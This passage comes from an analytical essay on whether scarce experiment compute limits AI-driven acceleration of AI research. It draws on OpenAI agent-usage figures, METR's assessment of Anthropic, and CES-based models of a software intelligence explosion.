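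People's hit rates may not be much better. The participant who invented paired-head attention, a change to how the network relates words to one another, tried about 30 ideas over three days, and most of them failed. If it was the only success, the hit rate was also about 3%. But the invention made training 3.1% faster, while the average change from autoresearch gave an improvement of about 0.5%. One successful case is weak evidence about people in general, but it suggests that we should compare the size of the improvements agents find as well as how often their tests succeed.

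The autoresearch procedure would be very slow at larger scale. If every change builds on the previous best version, the tests have to run one after another. In the testing funnel, a run at 1/1000 of frontier compute took 3 days, so 700 consecutive runs would take 2,100 days, or nearly six years, while using only 0.7 of a frontier run's compute. A laboratory could test many changes at once, but it would have to check whether the successful ones still help when combined.

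Agents have produced more directly useful results on kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to write programs and improves the most successful ones over many rounds. Google reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel for training Gemini by 23% and found a better job-scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026, wrote a version of a kernel used in AlphaFold that was more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set that task said the system used a similar strategy to the best people but executed it better.

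A short test is enough to check a faster kernel, but the changes autoresearch found would still have to go through the funnel. Agents have therefore had their clearest practical successes where experiment compute is least likely to be the limit.

### Agents at work in OpenAI

The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $150 in June 2026 to $600 by late August, according to Willison's (2026) description of a chart in OpenAI's September report. By October it had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). That is twice what a person on $150 an hour earns in an eight-hour day. These figures use the prices customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be lower.

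Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) also reports that the average researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

The agents also completed more of their tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October they succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise could be due to changes in which tasks researchers gave them. The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of assignments to launch runs and 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

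Weitzman would count much of this work as processing ideas. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers can now try out experimental tools in one day instead of several. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also says that researchers run more experiments than before. But it warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

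OpenAI's measured progress has so far risen much less than its use of agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November figures, reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024. Most of the growth in agent use came after June, so its effects may not have reached finished models yet.

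A survey in the November report comes close to the doubling test for a binding constraint. OpenAI asked researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's compute and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of staff. Suppose a team's progress is proportional to staff^a × compute^b, as in the computer vision study. If the two losses would reduce progress equally, 0.6^a = 0.7^b, so b is 1.43 times a. If the exponents add up to 1, they are 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for staff. Doubling compute would then speed up progress by 50%, and doubling staff would speed it up by 33%.

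By this calculation, compute is a tighter constraint than researchers at OpenAI, whereas researchers were the tighter constraint in computer vision before 2022. The evidence is weak because only about 100 people took part, the questions were hypothetical, and a team that gives up compute for three months may just postpone its large experiments. The answers also imply that losing the agents would slow a team by only 19%, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger gains that staff at Anthropic report.

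### Who has the ideas

If agents do the work but people still choose what to work on, human direction could limit progress even when compute and AI labour are plentiful. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. AI models helped implement those ideas.

This had begun to change by the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. Some researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that people have to check before scaling it up.

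Agents that gain only 1% on their own in the speedrun might still speed up a laboratory considerably if people supply the hard-to-find ideas and leave the coding and tuning to agents. The speedrun experiment did not test this combination. METR says a comparison of people with and without AI help would be difficult to organise but very informative. It also cites its own earlier work, in which people sometimes did worse with AI help than without it.

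### Why Anthropic's models improve faster

The most detailed outside study of a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

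thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main conclusions. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on how the researchers analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make later progress look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks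 than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Most of the effect comes from AI helping people rather than from agents working alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

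Employees who use Anthropic's most capable internal model rate themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If progress has only doubled, scarce compute is one possible reason for the gap. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, and the newest model has had little time to affect finished products.

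Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiment compute deserves a large share of the credit. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is what a company uses for research and development. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test more ideas. If labour and compute both double, progress also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

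METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't contradict Tadepalli, because experiments can use more compute without larger training runs. Anthropic spent an estimated 4.94 times as much on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. If experiment compute grew by the same factor, that growth alone could have doubled the pace, since Greenblatt's formula gives 4.94^0.45 = 2.05.

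This probably overstates its contribution. The total includes final training runs and the chips that run Anthropic's agents, and some of the money may have paid for higher prices rather than more chips. Progress was slower before October 2025, but compute was already growing then. If improvements were getting harder to find, part of the extra compute would have been needed just to maintain the old pace.

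The division between AI and compute affects whether Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and it applies only if AI, rather than extra compute, could plausibly be the cause. The company told investors in November that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

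METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The public version of its assessment leaves out much of the analysis. Anthropic's compute spending was growing very fast, and a company that can add chips this quickly may never run short of compute for experiments, even if the same agents would soon run short with a fixed number of chips.

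## Whether better algorithms loosen the limit

In Weitzman's economy, discoveries raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more tests. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't expand its testing this way, but better algorithms let it do more with the chips it has. If automated researchers need half as much compute, the laboratory can run twice as many. It is less clear whether it can also run twice as many useful experiments. The answer matters for whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed.

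### Two numbers that describe the loop

Leaving out a constant, Whitfill and Wu write the speed of progress as

Ȧ = A^φ × F(E, L)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, E is experiments and L is cognitive labour. F is the CES function, which combines E and L with elasticity of substitution σ.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(φ − 1) × F^λ. If φ is 1, a fixed set of researchers and experiments raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0.5, that percentage halves each time efficiency quadruples, because improvements get harder to find.

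The exponent λ describes how much a laboratory gains from doing more research at once. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers and experiments makes progress only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The simplified version of Weitzman's economy corresponds to φ = 0 and λ = 1, if A counts ideas and testing is proportional to A. Ȧ is then proportional to A, so growth is steady. Growth would accelerate if φ were higher and fade if it were lower.

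### If experiments get cheaper, and if they don't

Suppose AI systems do all the cognitive labour, so that L grows in proportion to A. Suppose also that σ is below 1, so the scarcer input limits progress.

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed per experiment at the same rate as the compute needed per AI researcher, E grows in proportion to A too. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so Ȧ is proportional to A^(φ + λ). Growth explodes if φ + λ exceeds 1, and σ makes no difference because neither input becomes scarcer relative to the other.

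But useful experiments may have to stay close to frontier size. If the laboratory uses its better algorithms to train a stronger model with the same compute, a test at a tenth of frontier scale takes as much compute as before. As labour grows, F then approaches a ceiling and Ȧ becomes proportional to A^φ alone, so an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

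With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, φ + λ is above 1, so growth explodes if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. It doesn't explode if the number of experiments is fixed, because φ alone is below 1. The next table shows the growth rate of efficiency as a percentage of its initial rate, using equal weights and ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71).

| Efficiency compared with the start | Experiments get cheaper | Number of experiments is fixed |
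|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 126% | 54% |
| 100 times | 158% | 23% |
| 1,000 times | 200% | 8% |
| 1 million times | 398% | 0.3% |

The explosion in the middle column starts slowly. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 8 months, each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about five years, and the next ten take about two and a half. Efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after about ten years, so the formula must stop being accurate before then. With a fixed number of experiments and the same starting pace, a thousandfold gain takes about 27 years instead of five.

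Easy substitution could also produce an explosion with a fixed number of experiments. If σ is above 1, an explosion again requires φ + λ > 1. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of α, it requires φ + (1 − α) × λ > 1. With equal weights, the left side is 0.8 in the example, so growth still fades, though more slowly than when σ is below 1.

### What Davidson and Whitfill concluded

Whitfill and Wu originally assumed that better algorithms give a laboratory more labour but no more experiments. Davidson objected that if software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can also run twice as many experiments. Whitfill worked through the mathematics, agreed that an explosion is then possible with σ below 1, and said this had changed his view.

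Whitfill also considered what happens if the two kinds of efficiency improve at different rates. If φ is 0.5 for labour but 0.3 for experiments, and λ is 0.6 for both, then φ + λ is 1.1 for labour and 0.9 for experiments. The efficiency of experiments then improves too slowly to sustain an explosion, which also holds back improvement in the efficiency of labour.

The two rates could easily differ. AI researchers mostly use inference, while many experiments are training runs. A technique that compresses a finished model reduces the compute AI researchers need to think, but not the compute needed to test a new architecture. One participant in the discussion suggested that the gap could narrow if research shifts from testing architectures to producing training data, since models generate data through inference. Whitfill thought it fairly reasonable to assume that the same advances help both,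 but wanted more discussion of that assumption.

For near-frontier experiments, he argued that the gains cancel out, because better algorithms make research compute and frontier training compute more productive by the same factor. He suggested that a lab might get around this by not making its frontier model more capable. Davidson agreed that a lab could keep training models of a fixed capability with less and less compute, at least for a while.

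Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute for experiments, a frontier run takes 100 units, and each test takes a tenth as much as a frontier run, so the laboratory can run 100 tests. If algorithms become twice as efficient and it still uses 100 units for the frontier run, it gets a better model but can run only 100 tests. If it instead trains an equally good model with 50 units, each test takes 5 units and it can run 200.

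Laboratories sometimes shrink their largest runs. OpenAI, for instance, used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. But shrinking runs is less effective when a method's advantage depends on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so a laboratory that cut its runs tenfold would lose almost half that advantage. It might also miss methods that only work in larger runs.

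Reality is probably between the two cases. Suppose the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to A^ε, where ε is 1 if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher, and 0 if it doesn't fall at all. With σ below 1, the condition for an explosion becomes φ + ε × λ > 1. In the example, ε has to exceed 0.83, so each doubling of efficiency must allow at least 1.8 times as many useful experiments.

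If Davidson is right that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, an explosion is possible even with σ below 1, but the evidence that σ is above 1 is also weaker. The price of useful compute would then have fallen faster between 2014 and 2024 than Whitfill and Wu assumed. When Whitfill recalculated σ for raw compute, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

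### How high the returns have been

Economists often combine φ and λ into one number, the returns to research:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1. In the example, r is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If research inputs and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the inputs, so researchers can estimate r without knowing φ and λ separately.

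Ho and Whitfill estimated r with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and staff by about 2.3, which are 1.3 and 0.85 in natural logarithms. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, their guess at its share of research spending, so the weighted average growth of inputs was about 1.15. Their figure for efficiency growth was 1.1, or a factor of about three a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

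They also estimated r from the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives central estimates of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision. These figures suggest that growth would accelerate if every research input grew with efficiency.

If experiments don't become more plentiful, only labour responds to better algorithms. With σ = 1 and a compute weight of two thirds, labour has a weight of one third, so Ho and Whitfill divide r by three. This reduces the central estimates to 0.63 for language models, 0.42 for computer vision and 0.32 for OpenAI. Only the upper end of the range for language models stays above 1, at 1.07.

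This threefold cut helps show what is at stake, but it follows from the assumption that better algorithms leave the number of experiments unchanged and isn't a separate finding. If experiments get cheaper as fast as researchers do, the cut disappears. If σ is below 1, the cut grows as labour accumulates.

The estimates of r are also poor. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which came mainly from computer vision. Data from one company leave out the academic research it uses. Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. The formula also implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but real experiments take time to finish.

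Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is more optimistic, although it also assumes σ = 1 and a fixed amount of compute for experiments. It lowers its estimates of r because compute is limited, but raises them because AI systems get smarter as well as more numerous. This gives a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In about 60% of its simulations, progress accelerates after AI has fully automated research.

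Forethought also assumes that efficiency has a limit, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its level when full automation begins. In its simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away (about 33 doublings), r drops to 1 after about 33 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 5.5 doublings. Progress would therefore accelerate only until efficiency had improved about 50-fold. It would then slow down, but at first would still be much faster than today. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year.

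### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of existing data won't settle this and that researchers need to run experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and testing how well algorithms found with small training runs work in large ones. If these algorithms usually work in large runs, limited compute would be less of a bottleneck.

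A test of this kind could measure ε fairly directly. Two teams could look for improvements with the same total compute, one using only small runs and the other using fewer, larger ones. If the first team's methods still worked at full scale, shrinking experiments would sacrifice little. But checking this requires a frontier run, which only a few companies can afford.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. Existing studies infer this from published models, which differ in both. Training models with old and new methods on old and new datasets would separate the two. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if data were the main source of progress.

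### Smarter researchers as well as more of them

The explosion conditions above assume that better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but not their ability. But better algorithms also make models more capable, and more capable models may do better research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight other economists, calculates how strong this feedback has to be for progress to accelerate without more chips or people.

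Cunningham and his co-authors measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a model gains about 4.5 points. They take r to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. Progress then keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that is accurate, productivity rose only 9% per point. It would have to rise roughly tenfold over the 16 points to meet the threshold.

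The comparison overstates AI's effect, because the fourfold gain applies to people's work and not to experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, making labour four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points, that averages 3% per point, a fifth of what is needed. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and the average would hide a recent jump. Users of Anthropic's best internal model now rate themselves 12 times as productive, though that model is also more capable.

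AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and his co-authors give the example of two processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other. Agents have been most successful with kernels and other changes that take little compute to test. If testing new architectures still takes large runs, progress could accelerate for a while and then slow to the pace of architecture research.

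In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say an acceleration might fade because of shortages of experiments, inference compute, training compute or data. They don't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Fast progress alone wouldn't show that AI had started a self-reinforcing acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with the rising difficulty of research. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. The number can exceed 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because a company keeps buying chips.

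### An explosion model without experiments

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers only the compute that runs automated researchers. In his model, AI systems do some research tasks and people do the rest. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. The same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

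Tadepalli estimates the returns for each, which have to exceed 1. For capability, he infers growth from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and gets returns of 3.45. For efficiency, he divides the logarithmic growth rate of work per unit of inference compute, 0.92 (about 2.5 times a year), by that of research staff, 0.86 (about 2.4 times a year). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

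Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different input values. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and the data are too noisy and too historical to support a precise probability. The model also leaves out experiment compute. As a rough correction, applying Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut to the efficiency returns lowers the central estimate to 0.36 and even the upper end of the interval to 0.84. So the 49% applies if experiments never run short of compute, or if they come to need less of it along with everything else.

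Efficiency growth is also the most uncertain input. One of the four estimates Tadepalli combines counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and puts their growth at 0.09 a year. Using this estimate alone would reduce the efficiency returns to 0.1. That may be too pessimistic for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, which would have a strong reason to look for methods suited to its own scale.

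### Sharing chips between thinking and testing

Automated researchers and experiments can use the same chips, so a laboratory short of experiments could run fewer automated researchers and use the freed chips for experiments. If each experiment still needs as much compute as before, the CES function gives the best split of chips as automated researchers come to need less. The table starts from a case in which an equal split is best.

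| Compute per AI researcher | Best share for experiments if σ = 0.71 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/100 of today's | 79% | 50% | 1% |
| 1/10,000 of today's | 93% | 50% | 0.01% |

When σ is below 1, reducing the compute that AI researchers need for thinking frees chips for experiments, but the gain is limited. A laboratory that starts with its chips split equally between thinking and experiments can at most double its experiments by moving all its chips to them. In AI 2027's scenario, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for experiments and 5–10% for AI researchers, so moving all of the researchers' chips would increase experiments by only 14% to 29%.

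If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for both equally, the best split would stay at 50% whatever the value of σ. Changes in how laboratories divide their chips could therefore show whether experiments are becoming relatively scarce. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for AI coding doesn't settle this, because its agents took over new tasks at the same time, which is a good reason to give them more chips even if experiments are scarce.

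*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that one extra point of capability is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If companies spend efficiently, the resulting percentage increase in total research effort is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, this share would have to be about half if a point is worth 30% more researchers. If a point is worth only 15% more, it would have to be the whole budget, leaving nothing for people or experiments. The underlying data are from 2023 and combine two studies, so the true value of a point could be higher.

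### If the supply of chips keeps growing

The analysis so far has held the stock of chips fixed, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by about 3.3 times a year. More chips can increase the number of experiments even if better algorithms don't. If σ is below 1, then once labour is abundant, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/(1 − φ) times that of experiments. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, this factor is 1.2. If experiments grow by 3.3 times a year, efficiency grows by 3.3^1.2 = 4.2 times a year. If experiments only double each year, efficiency grows by 2.3 times a year, and if they stop growing, efficiency growth fades towards zero.

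The supply of chips would then set the pace of algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in chips would slow it too. Better automated researchers could bring a temporary gain but wouldn't change the long-run rate.

The number of near-frontier experiments grows only if experiment compute grows faster than the size of frontier runs. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If this continued while the chip stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the number of frontier-sized runs the world's chips could handle would fall by 18% to 34% a year. Laboratories could avoid this by letting their largest runs grow more slowly, but their models would then improve less from scale.

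Some methods may help only in larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme formula in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If algorithms worked this way, even a laboratory that could test every idea without using any compute would eventually need more chips to keep improving its models.

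A company that sells its models can use the extra revenue from better algorithms to buy those chips, which brings back Weitzman's original loop. If a 1% gain in efficiency allowed it to buy enough chips for 1% more experiments, ε would be 1 even if each experiment took as much compute as before. In the example, progress would explode as long as the increase in experiments was more than 0.83%. Nobody has measured how many more chips companies buy when their algorithms improve, and AI companies have so far paid for much of their expansion with investors' money.

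*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two more feedback loops that could increase the supply of compute, one through better chip technology and one through greater chip production. Both could relieve a shortage of experiments even if better algorithms alone couldn't.

These loops are slower than a change in software. Anthropic orders much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and new data centres also need electricity, capital and permission to build. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. If efficiency doubled every two months, it would double six to nine times before chips ordered at the start arrived. Until then, a laboratory could run more experiments only by using less compute for each one or by taking chips from other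 uses.
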